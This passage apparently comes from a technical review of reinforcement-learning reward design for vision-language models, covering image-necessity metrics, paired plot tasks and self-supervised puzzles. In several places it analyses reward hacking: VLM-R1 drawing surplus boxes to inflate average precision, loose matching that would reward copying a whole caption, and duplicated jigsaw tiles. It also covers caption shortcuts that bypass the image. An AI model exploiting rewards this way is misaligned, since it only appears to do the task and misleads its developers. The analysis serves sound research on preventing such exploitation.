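Six successes with the image and one without give 0.375 − 0.0625, or about 0.31. Sixteen successes with the image and none without give the maximum of 1, but the model would initially learn nothing from that question. The second condition is therefore $0 < b_i < 1$, which means the sample contains both right and wrong answers.

*VisNec* (2026) uses "visual necessity" for a different measure, how much the image reduces the model's prediction error on a reference answer. This measure suits supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference. Success rates suit reinforcement learning better because they come from the same check that determines the reward.

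For a whole benchmark, Ye and colleagues calculate chance-corrected blind retention:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here $a_{\text{image}}$ and $a_{\text{blind}}$ are one model's accuracy with and without the images, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Subtracting $c$ matters a great deal on multiple-choice tests. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.493 with images and 0.409 without. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse it scored 0.465 and 0.394. The uncorrected ratios are nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.85. But random guessing scores 0.377 on BLINK and 0.260 on MathVerse, and subtracting these gives retentions of 0.27 and 0.66. On MathVerse, then, the model kept about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy without the images. Retention is unreliable when a model barely beats chance with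 the images. Another model, InternVL3-9B, beat chance by 0.026 on one set of questions, and its retention was −2.4.

Both measures describe a model before training, so neither can rule out a shortcut that the model finds during training. Xiang and colleagues attributed their blind gains to one such shortcut, regularities across problems. A designer can use the audit to discard bad tasks without using much compute, but still needs a blind run.

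### One question, two pictures

The constructed tasks are coordinate plots with labelled points. In one plot with eight points, the lowest is K8, at (−1, −1). The model must give the x-coordinate of the lowest point, so the answer is −1. A second version moves K8 to (6, −1) and changes nothing else. The question is the same and K8 is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6.

A model that ignores the image has the same input both times. If it always gives its most probable answer, it must give the same answer to both versions, and no answer equals both −1 and 6. Let $C_{j,a}$ and $C_{j,b}$ be 1 when the model is right on the first and second image of pair $j$, and 0 when it is wrong. Accuracy over $N$ pairs is

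$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

For the model that ignores the image, at least one factor in every product is zero, so its pair accuracy is zero even if it has learned which answers are common. The proof assumes that the model doesn't answer at random. A model that picked at random each time from the 14 coordinates these scenes use would solve about one pair in 196 by chance.

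Pairing keeps a model from passing the test without the image, but it doesn't by itself keep the model from earning the reward that way. During training, each image is a separate prompt with its own five rollouts, so a model that always answered −1 would earn the reward on the first K8 plot. A blind strategy fails in training because the answers vary from scene to scene in ways that the wording doesn't reveal. In an audit of the training prompts, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model got 133 of 46,080 responses right without the image, a rate of 0.003. For 92.9% of the prompts, the image helped and the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

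The training set has 2,880 prompts from 720 scenes, each with 8 or 12 points. Each scene has two images, and each image has two questions, one about the coordinate of the point that fits the relation and one about its label. In a third of the scenes, the target moves in the second image, as with K8. In another third, a different point becomes the target, and in the rest the picture changes but the answer does not. Half the reward for each response is for a correct answer and half is for the required format. Because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, a model can't earn anything merely by changing its answer when the picture changes, which was a risk with Xu's penalty for answers that stayed the same when video frames were shuffled.

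### Training on the constructed scenes

Ye and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on these prompts with the image encoder and projector frozen. They tested it on new scenes with 20 points, more than any training scene contained. They had also planned to include results from new scenes with 8 and 12 points, but those scenes failed a condition set in advance that a caption written without knowledge of the question must not reveal too many answers. The untrained model, given only a caption, answered 57% of the 8-point questions correctly, compared with 13% of the 20-point ones.

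On the 20-point scenes, discovery accuracy rose from 0.425 to 0.740 after 30 steps and 0.875 after 100. A run with a different random seed reached 0.895. The model also improved on the easier questions about the same scenes, though it had never trained on those questions. Its accuracy rose from 0.610 to 0.890 on cued readout and from 0.620 to 0.950 on locating a named point.

Discovery kept improving long after the reward levelled off. The training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on a separate set of 20-point scenes, used to track progress, rose from 0.675 at step 10 to 0.800 at step 30 and 0.910 at step 100. Stopping when the reward levelled off would have lost much of the benefit. A nearly perfect reward on 8 and 12 points evidently left room to improve on 20, and the few remaining mistakes still provided some training signal.

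Training improved the model both at picking out the target and at reading its coordinate. On 35 of the 200 test questions, the untrained model could not name the right point at all, and 30 steps of training raised its discovery accuracy there from 0.143 to 0.629. On the other 165, where it could already name the point, accuracy rose from 0.485 to 0.764. A designer may not need to train the two skills together. When the researchers replaced the discovery questions with ones that named the point, and kept the questions about labels, discovery accuracy reached between 0.695 and 0.720 after 30 steps, compared with between 0.730 and 0.760 in the matching discovery-trained runs.

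### Removing the image, and adding a shortcut

The trained model needs the image to answer discovery questions. When grey canvases replaced the test images, it got 0 of 200 right. That score is partly luck, because the model fell back on answering 0, which is never a coordinate in these scenes. On a larger set of scenes without images, all the models got about 7% right, as expected from guessing among 14 coordinates.

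The other control replaced the training images with grey canvases. After 30 steps, this model scored 0.385 with real test images, slightly below the untrained model. Across four seeds, training on real images beat training on grey ones by 0.335 to 0.380. On Geometry3K, by contrast, grey training had recovered at least half of the gain from real images.

This is strong evidence that the training images produced the improvement, but the outcome was close to inevitable because the task left the model almost no way to answer correctly without the image. In the first grey run, the share of correct answers during training was 0.0008 at the start and 0.031 at step 30. Almost every group of rollouts was entirely wrong, so the model had little to learn from except the format reward. The experiment doesn't show what a model learns when it can earn the reward either by using the image or by some easier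 method.

A further experiment does. Ye and colleagues kept the real images, the questions and the reward, and added a caption of each image to the prompt. A larger model had written the captions without seeing the questions. Captions alone were enough for the untrained model to answer 0.580 of the discovery questions on 8-point scenes and 0.445 on 12-point scenes, so the answer was often available in text. These are averages over three seeds after 30 steps, with no captions at test:

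| Training prompts | Share correct in training, step 30 | Discovery gain, 20 points | Locating gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question | 0.97–0.99 | 0.323 | 0.139 |
| Image, caption and question | 0.97–0.99 | 0.120 | 0.043 |

The captions cut the discovery gain by nearly two thirds, but a developer could not have seen this in the reward curves because both groups of models were answering nearly every training question correctly.

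The researchers also tested the second group with captions, in case those models had scored lower only because they had learned to expect a caption and then had to do without it. With captions, they scored between 0.610 and 0.655, still below every model trained without captions. Relying on captions could itself have lowered these scores, because captions of 20-point scenes contain few of the answers, but the experiment was designed to produce that kind of shortcut. The shortcut was only partial because many training questions still required the image, which probably explains why the models improved at all.

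This experiment gives the best support for input grounding as a design property, because it varies whether the image is necessary while keeping the image present and the reward attainable. It also shows that adding a description to the prompt, which makes a hard visual task easier to learn, can remove the need to learn it from the image.

### How far the skill transfers

The researchers built their paired locating tests before the training scenes and never trained on them. After 100 training steps, accuracy rose from 0.768 to 0.948 on 600 pairs, and from 0.728 to 0.937 on a newly generated copy of the test. At step 30, accuracy on the first test had risen by 0.162 with real training images and by 0.002 with grey ones.

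That is good evidence that the model had not just memorised scenes, but those tests still consist of labelled points in coordinate plots. On paired cued-readout plots drawn in a different style, accuracy rose only from 0.673 to 0.707 in one run and 0.727 in a repeat. Accuracy on a table-reading test started at 0.993, so it could hardly improve. The model also got better at finding a point's nearest neighbour, a relation it had not trained on. With 5 points in the plot, it solved 33 of 80 pairs at step 30, up from 19, and with 20 points it solved 28, up from 22. This task had no grey-trained model for comparison.

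Ye and colleagues also built a second collection of 3,000 image pairs with three question templates. In all four configurations they tried, training improved cued readout by 0.15 to 0.23 but did not improve locating. A model needs the image to read a marked value, but can do so without searching. Evidently, the question must require the particular visual operation the designer wants, as well as the image.

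### Mixing constructed and ordinary questions

How much constructed data does a training set need? Ye and colleagues mixed the coordinate scenes with ViRL39K, a collection of ordinary visual reasoning questions, and kept the total at 7,200 prompts over 30 steps. They then measured discovery on 20-point development scenes and accuracy on 4,239 held-out ViRL39K questions:

| Constructed share of training | Discovery gain | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
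|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0 | 0.509 |
| None | −0.010 | 0.548 |
| One third | 0.275 | 0.519 |
| Two thirds | 0.270 | 0.522 |
| All | 0.330 | 0.419 |

Training on ordinary questions alone did not improve discovery. A mixture with one third constructed data produced over 80% of the full gain, and raising the share to two thirds added nothing measurable on these scenes. After 2,400 constructed prompts, the one-third mixture scored 0.745, compared with 0.675 for the fully constructed run, but the mixture had also been trained on 4,800 ordinary prompts.

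Training only on constructed scenes lowered ordinary accuracy on ViRL39K from 0.509 to 0.419. Scores also fell from 0.682 to 0.532 on MathVista, a collection of visual maths questions, and from 0.536 to 0.457 on BLINK. The loss on ViRL39K was almost entirely in multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 0.640 to 0.325. On questions with numerical or free-text answers, the model stayed within 0.05 of the others. The constructed questions never offer options, so the model may have become worse at choosing among them without any loss of visual ability, but nobody has tested this explanation. Whatever the cause, the results show that a task can satisfy both halves of the design rule and still make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

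The one-third mixture avoided the damage and scored slightly above the untrained model on all three tests. But it improved the ViRL39K score by only 0.010, compared with 0.039 for training on ordinary questions with no constructed data. Each mixture had only one run, so small differences between mixtures, such as the one between one third and two thirds, may be noise.

The mixtures don't establish that $\Delta q$ predicts how much a model will learn. The average $\Delta q$ of the training data rose from 0.126 with ordinary questions to 0.249 with constructed ones, but the share of coordinate scenes rose almost exactly in line with it. The discovery gain could therefore come from the image's measured contribution or from practice on plots that resemble the test. Training on ordinary photographs chosen for a high $\Delta q$ would separate the two explanations.

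### Beyond coordinate plots

Training left the visual weights unchanged, so the 7-billion-parameter model must have improved by learning to use the features it already extracted from the picture. Other work suggests that models have plenty of room to improve in this way. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL's output hardly responded to a change in the image. In each of six models, a simple classifier using the image encoder's output could still tell changed images from unchanged ones with 72% to 79% accuracy. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) likewise found that the evidence for the right answer was readable in the middle layers of three models but had little effect on the output until the last layers.

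The conclusion is also limited because the encoder was frozen, and training the language model cannot recover a detail that the encoder discards. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that post-training changes the visual representations when the encoder is also trained, and that reinforcement learning changes them more strongly than supervised training does. Ye and colleagues trained the encoder only in the long geometry runs, where locating declined, so the effect of constructed scenes on a trainable encoder is still unknown.

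They also leave tests on natural images for future work. A similar idea has worked on photographs, though with weaker controls. In *Same or Not?*, Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models to decide whether two similar product photographs show the same object, rewarding correct yes-or-no answers on 561,000 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL improved from 53.0% to 67.0% on average over six tests of fine visual distinctions. On animals and plants, which were not in the training data, it rose from 54.4% to 73.7%. Its scores on general image benchmarks changed by no more than about two points. A 1-billion-parameter model improved by only 2.9 points on average.

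In a smaller version of the experiment, non-matching pairs chosen at random, such as a mug and a fan, gave an average of 58.6%, while pairs of look-alike objects gave 63.1%. Both kinds of pair require the images, but only the look-alikes require the model to see fine detail. As with the marked values in the coordinate plots, how much the model has to see in the image matters, not just whether the task needs the image.

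Marsili and colleagues balanced yes and no answers, so a model should gain little from the wording alone. But their comparisons cover only the choice of pairs, the amount of data and the training method. They don't include training without images, so we don't know how much a model would improve that way. The photographs may also contain a shortcut that plots avoid. Nearly a quarter of the images are artificially generated look-alikes, added as non-matching partners, and a model that learned to spot generated images could often answer "no" without comparing the objects. This is probably not the main source of the gain, because the gain transfers to birds, art and wildlife. Ye and colleagues guarded against such giveaways in their test by checking that simple classifiers could not tell the two versions of a scene apart.

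The training images can be synthetic. *VisionFoundry* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on synthetic images improved scores on every visual perception benchmark tested, with especially large gains on CV-Bench, which includes photographs. Effects on general benchmarks varied by model.

A skill learned with short answers could have much less effect when the model reasons at length. The discovery tests allow at most 32 tokens, too few for much reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, held a model's own written reasoning fixed, minus its conclusion, and swapped the image for one in which the opposite object was in front. In seven open models, the swap moved these answers by only 2 to 9 points on rendered scenes, but moved direct answers by up to 77 points. Once a model has written down a spatial relation, it mostly follows its own text. In a pilot on one model, Zhang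 restored some reliance on the image in natural photographs by fine-tuning on fixed explanations with answers that the image determined.

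## Which automatically checked image tasks improve general visual skill?

When a program draws a coordinate plot, the answers to questions about it are already known, but a photograph comes with no such answers. One solution is to have a program alter the photograph, or a description of it, and ask the model to find or undo the change. The program can rotate the picture, shuffle tiles cut from it, hide a patch, or insert a false detail into the caption. Because the change is recorded, a fixed rule can check the reply without hand labelling.

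Rotation and jigsaw puzzles depend on the image more than most tasks do. When the program picks the rotation or tile order at random, the wording of the question gives no clue to the answer, so a model that can't see the image can only guess. Its chance of being right is one in four with four possible rotations, one in 24 with four shuffled tiles and one in 362,880 with nine. It is still unclear whether training on these puzzles improves performance on anything else.

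### One false detail in a caption

In *ViCrit*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their task from PixMo-Cap, a collection of images with human-written captions averaging 196 words. They instructed GPT-4 to list each caption's noun phrases of two to five words, pick one at random, and replace it with something that looks similar but is clearly different. In their examples, a phone's low battery level becomes a high one, and the on-screen name Eastwood becomes Westwood. The instructions favoured small background objects and text inside the image. The 384,000 images yielded 875,000 altered captions, each with one inserted error.

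The model sees the image and the altered caption, reasons in writing, and names the false phrase. Naming it earns 0.9 and following the required format earns 0.1. The model may copy extra words on either side of the phrase, as long as they appear in the original caption. Taken literally, this rule would give full marks to a reply that copied the whole altered caption, because the reply would contain the false phrase and all the words around it would match the original. The paper mentions no limit on length. The trained models evidently didn't copy whole captions, since they did reasonably well on a separate test that demands the exact phrase.

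An ordinary question such as "How many red cars are there?" covers much less of the image, because the model can ignore everything but the cars. Here the error could be in any phrase, so the model has to check the caption against the picture one claim at a time. If a caption has 40 noun phrases, a random pick is right only one time in 40. However, a model that reads in order and stops at the first mismatch will check only about half of the phrases on average. The task also trains a model to find false statements but not omissions, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they argue that it demands as much perception as perfect captioning. Their reasoning is that a model that did the task flawlessly could correct a caption repeatedly until it was right.

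It's also less certain that this task requires the image. A changed phrase can contradict another sentence in the caption, or its style can reveal that GPT-4 wrote it and a person wrote the rest. Asking for plausible replacements helps, but the researchers didn't train a model without the images, so we don't know how often a model could find the error from the text alone. Some of the human captions also contain mistakes. The researchers corrected these in their test set but describe no such correction for the training set, where a model would get no reward for finding a genuine mistake.

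They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO and, as a comparison, trained the same models to write PixMo-Cap captions by ordinary supervised learning. These are average scores on eight general benchmarks, which cover visual maths, charts, general knowledge and simple geometric perception:

| Model | Untrained | Trained to write captions | Trained to find the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 50.6 | 48.4 | 53.0 |
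| 72 billion parameters | 59.8 | 60.8 | 63.2 |

Training to find errors raised all eight scores at both model sizes. The smaller model's gains ranged from 0.2 points on MMStar to 6.4 points on CharXiv, a test of reasoning about scientific charts. The share of the smaller model's captions that mentioned something not in the picture, measured on a sample of COCO photographs, fell from 28.0% to 25.2% after training to find errors and to 25.5% after training on captions. Only training to find errors raised this model's other scores.

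This comparison changes both the task and the training method, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from looking for errors. Some of it may come from practice at reasoning. Three of the eight benchmarks test visual maths, which other models have improved on after training with blank images or no images. The gains on charts and on VLMsAreBlind, a set of easy questions about shapes and lines, are harder to explain as practice at reasoning.

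The models' scores on the trained task make these gains harder to explain. Wang and colleagues wrote a test of 607 altered captions with eight types of error. The smaller model's score rose from 21.9% to 35.6%. The larger model's rose only from 42.4% to 43.0%, yet it gained more on the general benchmarks. If general skill improved because the model got better at catching false details, the larger model's score on this test should have risen more. After training, the smaller model outscores InternVL2.5-78B (32.7%) on this test but trails it by 5.7 points on the general benchmarks.

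Part of the explanation is that both models got much worse at certain kinds of error. On false text, accuracy fell from 46% to 22% for the smaller model and from 54% to 25% for the larger one. The larger model's accuracy on spatial relations also fell, from 28% to 17%. The researchers attribute the drops to an imbalance in the training data. This is believable for spatial errors, because GPT-4 was altering noun phrases and "to the left of" isn't one, but it's strange for text, which GPT-4 was told to choose more often. The relaxed match used in training is another possible cause. A model that learned to copy a few extra words would lose nothing in training but fail a test that requires the exact phrase, and it may be more likely to add words when copying quoted text. Analysing the wrong answers would settle which explanation is right.

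### Four puzzles on the same model

*SSL4RL* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared four puzzles under the same training settings. Computer-vision researchers had long used such puzzles to train image encoders, an approach called self-supervised learning because the labels come from the data itself. The model has to say how far an image has been turned (rotation), put shuffled tiles in order (jigsaw), identify which part of an image a cropped patch came from (position), or decide whether two altered pictures come from the same original (contrastive). In each puzzle, a fully correct answer earns the whole reward and any other answer earns none.

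They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on about 4,000 images from MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, and then measured accuracy on MMBench's questions. The untrained model scored 72.99. The researchers also made a harder version of each puzzle, with turns of 45 degrees instead of 90, a three-by-three grid instead of two-by-two, or stronger alterations:

| Puzzle | MMBench after easier version | MMBench after harder version |
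|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 80.38 | 79.16 |
| Position | 80.08 | 81.03 |
| Jigsaw | 77.82 | 75.12 |
| Contrastive | 69.27 | 77.89 |

The seven-point gain is less impressive than it first appears because the model trained on the test's images, though not on its answers. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model with the correct answers to 60% of the MMBench questions and tested it on the rest. It scored 84.93, compared with 81.35 for the rotation model and 72.63 for the untrained model. Rotation training therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from training on real answers, though the rotation model had probably also trained on the images in the remaining questions.

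Some of the gain may have little to do with vision. Rotation training raised accuracy from 38% to 88% on questions about social relations, such as whether two people are colleagues or a couple. It's hard to see how rotating photographs would teach a model to recognise these relations. The contrastive puzzle lowered the overall score but still raised accuracy on these questions to 81%, and the untrained 7-billion-parameter model already scored 92%. Most likely the small model could recognise the relations all along, and training on any of the four puzzles fixed some problem in how it answered.

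Results on other tests are more reassuring. Guo and colleagues tested the puzzle-trained models on four other benchmarks, including V*, which asks about small details in very large images, and RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, many of them seen from vehicles. Position training had the highest average, 53.1. The paper reports a gain of 7.27 points, but the untrained model's four scores average 46.6, not the printed 45.85, so the gain is about 6.5. Training on the jigsaw and rotation puzzles raised the average by about 5 points each, and even the contrastive puzzle raised it by about 2.

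### Why the contrastive puzzle failed

The contrastive task is as well grounded as the others, since a model without the pictures would be right only half the time, but it failed because it was too easy. The program had five ways to alter a picture, such as blurring, flipping or cropping it, and applied each with a probability of 0.2. If the choices are independent, about a third of the pictures ($0.8^5$) are unchanged, so the model can answer by checking whether two pictures look nearly identical. Its reward soon reached the maximum, after which almost every group of rollouts was entirely correct and gave no further training signal. When Guo and colleagues raised the probability to 0.8 and allowed tighter crops, the MMBench score rose by 8.6 points.

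The other puzzles also have shortcuts. Neighbouring jigsaw tiles share an edge, so a model can join them by continuing a line or an area of colour without recognising any objects. It can also use the fact that sky is usually at the top and grass at the bottom. In the position puzzle, a patch of brick can only have come from the part of the image that contains brick. The program may recolour the patch or turn it grey, which prevents matching by colour, but the model can still match by texture.

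The rotation puzzle may help because it teaches the model to compare two images carefully. Guo and colleagues suggest instead that it works because a sideways photograph conflicts with what the model knows about the world, such as that people stand upright. But their prompt shows the original image next to the rotated one, so the model can find the answer by comparing the two layouts. If a bright strip has moved from the top edge to the left, the model can work out the rotation without knowing that the strip is sky. Before training, the model was right only about 20% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it could not do even this simple comparison.

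A shortcut of this kind still differs from the text shortcuts in blind training, because the model has to look closely at both tiles to continue a line across their edge. That may be a skill worth practising. None of these researchers tested which cues their models used. An obvious experiment would be to trim the tile edges and see whether the gains on other tests grow or shrink.

### Seven tiles out of nine

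All-or-nothing scoring becomes less useful as puzzles grow. A model that guesses the order of four tiles is right once in 24 attempts, so about half of all groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one success. With nine tiles, only about one group in 23,000 does. Even a model that gets most tiles right receives no reward.

Two other projects give credit for partly solved jigsaws. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Jigsaw-R1*, reward the fraction of tiles in the right place. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, multiply that fraction by 0.2 unless the solution is perfect. With $K$ tiles, of which $c$ are correct, their reward is

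$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = K \\ 0.2 \cdot c/K & \text{if } c < K \text{ and each tile appears exactly once} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model places seven of nine tiles correctly and swaps the other two. This is the smallest possible error, because one tile can't be out of place alone. All-or-nothing scoring gives 0, the plain fraction of correct tiles gives 0.78, and the discounted rule gives 0.16.

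What matters in GRPO is how these rewards compare with the rest of the group. Take five rollouts in which one is perfect, one has seven tiles right and three have one tile right, which is the average for random guessing. Their advantages are:

| Tiles right | All-or-nothing | Plain fraction | Discounted fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.98 |
| 7 | −0.50 | 0.92 | −0.23 |
| 1 (three rollouts) | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.58 |

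Under the plain fraction, training makes the near miss more likely. Under the discounted rule, it makes the near miss slightly less likely, because a better answer is available. If the perfect rollout is replaced with another that has one tile right, all-or-nothing scoring gives every rollout an advantage of zero. Both of the other rules give the seven-tile answer an advantage of 2, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.2. The discount therefore has no effect until the model finds a complete solution, and then training makes incomplete ones less likely. This depends on GRPO's standard normalisation.

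Wu and colleagues report that their model failed to learn the nine-tile puzzle at all without partial credit. They don't compare the discounted rule with the plain fraction, so we don't know whether the discount itself helped.

Wu and colleagues give zero to any answer that repeats or omits a tile, because partial credit would otherwise allow reward hacking. Suppose the model can narrow tile 4 down to the top two places but no further. If it could repeat a tile, it could write 4 in both places and guarantee one match. A valid answer places tile 4 only once, so the model has to choose between them.

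### What the jigsaws improved

Wu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on nine-tile puzzles made from 118,000 COCO photographs. It then scored higher on all 13 of their image benchmarks, by 3.2 points on average. The largest gains, about 6 points each, were on MMStar's fine-detail questions, MMVP (spotting visual differences that models tend to miss) and DA-2K (judging which of two points is nearer). The smallest gain was 1.1 points, on MMBench.

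This is stronger evidence of better perception than most of the results on visual maths. The models had to answer these tests without writing out any reasoning, so practice at reasoning is a less likely explanation for the gain. The training images also came from a collection separate from the benchmarks' question sets. A control run with the same images and algorithm but an uninformative reward is still needed to show how much of the gain depends on solving the puzzle.

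Supervised training on the same jigsaws raised the average by only 1.2 points. On LISA-Grounding, where the model must locate something the question describes, supervised training lowered the score from 71.9 to 66.6, while reinforcement learning raised it to 74.5. *Jigsaw-R1* also found that reinforcement learning generalised better than supervised training, and that starting with a supervised stage could make later reinforcement learning less effective.

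Wu and colleagues then applied the jigsaw to ThinkLite-VL, a model other researchers had already trained for reasoning. In this run, unlike their others, they kept a KL penalty to protect the model's reasoning. Its average on the visual tests rose from 59.7 to 61.6. Changes in its scores on five reasoning benchmarks ranged from a gain of 4.3 points on MathVision to a loss of 0.9 on MMMU, so the extra visual training did no obvious harm to its reasoning.

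For video, the model put six shuffled clips in order. The researchers cut 5% of the frames from both ends of each clip so that the model couldn't match the last frame of one with the first frame of the next. They didn't trim the edges of image tiles in this way. With 16 frames per video, the score on AoTBench, which tests whether a model can tell which way time is running, rose by 6.2 points. Gains on the other twelve video benchmarks ranged from 0.6 to 2.9 points. Video models can readily learn to ignore the order of frames, so a puzzle that depends entirely on order is a sensible remedy, and it doesn't penalise correct answers.

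In the 3D version, the model ranks six marked points in a photograph by distance. Its score rose from 54.5 to 71.6 on DA-2K, a benchmark with almost the same task. It also rose on the seven other spatial benchmarks, but the gains varied widely, from 0.7 points on 3DSRBench to 15.3 on SAT-Real.

Two more ambitious 3D puzzles worked less well than depth ranking. In one, the model matched photographs of a scene to descriptions of how the camera had moved, and in the other, to camera positions marked on a view from above. Training on either gave about the same SAT-Real score as depth ranking, but the first lowered the 3DSRBench score by 1.5 points and the second lowered the SPARBench score by 1.4. Depth ranking beat the first on seven of the eight benchmarks and the second on all eight. Wu and colleagues suspect that current models understand 3D space too poorly to learn from such puzzles. That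 is plausible and would be easy to check from how often the untrained model solved them, but they don't report that figure.

*Jigsaw-R1* trains models on much smaller puzzles, mostly images cut into two pieces. Many questions asked only for the relative position of two pieces, with an all-or-nothing reward. Before training, the models did little better than chance even on two-piece puzzles. Afterwards, they were nearly perfect on these and could also solve puzzles with three pieces in a row, which they had never practised. Training also helped on other visual tasks, but how much depended on puzzle size, question type and image source.

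One of the paper's findings is that open models prompted to reason step by step before answering tended not to use that reasoning in their answers. The reward checks only the answer and the format, so it doesn't require the answer to agree with the reasoning.

### Difficulty, model size and fit

In *SSL4RL*, Guo and colleagues conclude that a puzzle's difficulty has to suit the model, because harder versions helped with the contrastive puzzle, made little difference to position and did some harm with rotation and jigsaws. Wu and colleagues found that nine jigsaw tiles worked better than four, and six video clips better than four. The two papers seem to disagree about jigsaws, but they used different rewards and model sizes. *SSL4RL* trained a 3-billion-parameter model on its nine-tile puzzle and gave no partial credit. The larger model in Wu and colleagues' study learned nothing from that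 kind of reward. The nine-tile puzzle may have been bad for the smaller model only because the model so rarely earned a reward.

Larger models appear to gain less from the puzzles. At 7 billion parameters, the best of the four original puzzles raised the MMBench score by only 1.4 points, from 86.4 to 87.7, and Guo and colleagues infer that the puzzles had become too easy. They tried larger grids and saw no improvement, but they were comparing averages calculated in different ways. The untrained model's printed score evidently gives more weight to question types with more questions, whereas the scores for the larger grids are plain means over the 20 types. On the plain mean, the untrained model scores 84.7, and the jigsaw-trained models score 86.1 with four tiles, 86.2 with nine and 85.7 with 25. All three grid sizes therefore helped a little, by similar amounts.

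The gains may be small because a model that already scores 86% on MMBench has little room to improve. After training on a much harder contrastive puzzle, in which it had to pick out an altered copy of an image from among look-alikes, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.4 points on MMBench, the same as with the original puzzles, but an average of 5.1 points on the four other benchmarks. The researchers don't report how the original puzzles affected those four scores at this size, so it isn't clear that the harder puzzle was any better. In *ViCrit*, the 72-billion-parameter model gained more than the smaller one, which is also evidence against a general rule that large models have nothing to learn from tasks like these.

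The choice of puzzle matters more when the target is narrow. The contrastive puzzle did badly on MMBench but beat rotation and the jigsaw at picking the right species or object from 200 names in ImageNet, a standard classification dataset. The untrained model got 57.1% right, the rotation model 58.5% and the contrastive model 61.8%. Guo and colleagues explain that the contrastive puzzle trains the model to recognise a thing despite changes of colour and framing, which classification also requires. The large gains from depth ranking on depth questions and from clip ordering on the direction of time fit the same pattern. However, position training did best on ImageNet, at 67.1%, even though it doesn't obviously resemble classification.

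The pattern does not fully hold on other models. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four puzzles raised the MMBench score by between 2.5 and 3.1 points, including the contrastive version that had failed on Qwen. Training the small Qwen model on a mixture of the four puzzles gave an MMBench score of 78.8, lower than training on rotation or position alone. A developer would have to try several puzzles on their own model and test each on images not used in training.

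### Surplus boxes

Drawing boxes around objects is closer to a practical skill than any of these puzzles, and it requires the image. But the reward in *VLM-R1* led its model to draw too many boxes because of how average precision works, and the model ended up worse at the task than before training.

Average precision is calculated by going down a ranked list of predicted boxes and recording, each time a box matches another true object, the share of boxes so far that were correct. Suppose a photograph contains three dogs and the model draws twelve boxes, of which only the first three are correct. The score is still perfect, because the nine wrong boxes come after every dog has been found.

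Surplus boxes can also go unpenalised when their category is absent from the photograph. The standard COCO calculation averages over categories and skips any category with no true object in the data. If the prompt asks for dogs, cats and bicycles, and the photograph contains only dogs, a box labelled "cat" does not lower the reward when that photograph is scored alone. Over a whole test collection, some other photograph contains a cat, so the category counts and the false box lowers its precision. A model can therefore learn to draw a box for every category in the prompt, earn a high reward on each image, and score poorly when the same metric is applied to the whole collection.

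The correction multiplies the score by the ratio of true objects to boxes drawn. It counts every box, whatever its rank or category, so it closes both gaps. The ratio can't exceed 1, so drawing too few boxes earns no bonus, and average precision already penalises missed objects. With the correction, training improved detection instead of harming it.

The same correction would suit the relaxed matching rule in *ViCrit*, where the problem is surplus words rather than surplus boxes. One could multiply the reward by the length of the false phrase divided by the length of the answer. A model that copied out a 196-word caption to be sure of including a two-word error would then receive about 1% of the full reward.

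## Does a reward that checks more facts resist exploitation better?

People call a reward dense for three different reasons. It may check more facts about a photograph, for example where the red cars are parked, the text on the road sign and whether the road is wet, as well as the number of red cars. It may grade the same facts more finely, as the partial-credit jigsaw rewards did by giving a higher score for seven correct tiles than for one. Or it may arrive more often, for example after every sentence of a response instead of once at the end.

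The main reason to expect a denser reward to resist hacking is that it can check more facts. Frequent feedback helps the algorithm attribute the reward to the right part of a response, but a frequent, finely graded reward can still leave the same facts unchecked as a coarse one.

Captions are a good test case because a detailed caption contains dozens of separate statements about one image, so a designer can choose how many to check. The captioning experiments below all use GRPO and give each caption a single score. They vary what the reward checks and how it grades, but not how often feedback arrives.

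### Noise and blind spots

Suppose that two captions of the same photograph support correct answers to 60% and 80% of the questions one could ask about it. The reward asks about each caption $n$ questions, chosen independently, and pays the share of correct answers. On average the better caption scores 0.2 higher, whatever $n$ is. The standard deviation of that gap is

$$\sigma_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4}{n}}$$

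which is about 0.63 with one question and 0.16 with sixteen. With one question, the better caption wins 32% of the time, loses 12% and ties the rest. With sixteen, it wins roughly 86% of the time.

Asking more questions makes the ranking more reliable by reducing independent noise, but such noise only slows training, as in Gao and colleagues' analysis. If the questions are a random sample of all possible questions, a reward that uses one question favours the same captions on average as a reward that uses sixteen. Extra questions make exploitation harder only if they cover facts that the reward would otherwise never check.

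### Rewarding a caption for the questions it answers

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) counts a caption as good if a reader who can't see the image could use the caption to answer questions about it. A large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote five multiple-choice questions for each image in a collection of photographs, charts and documents. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B then answered each question several times with the image and without it, with the options in a new order each time. The researchers kept the questions that the smaller model usually got right with the image and wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images.

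During training, the captioner sees an image and an instruction, but not the questions. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads the finished caption and answers $N$ questions sampled from those for the image. The reward for caption $c$ is the share it gets right:

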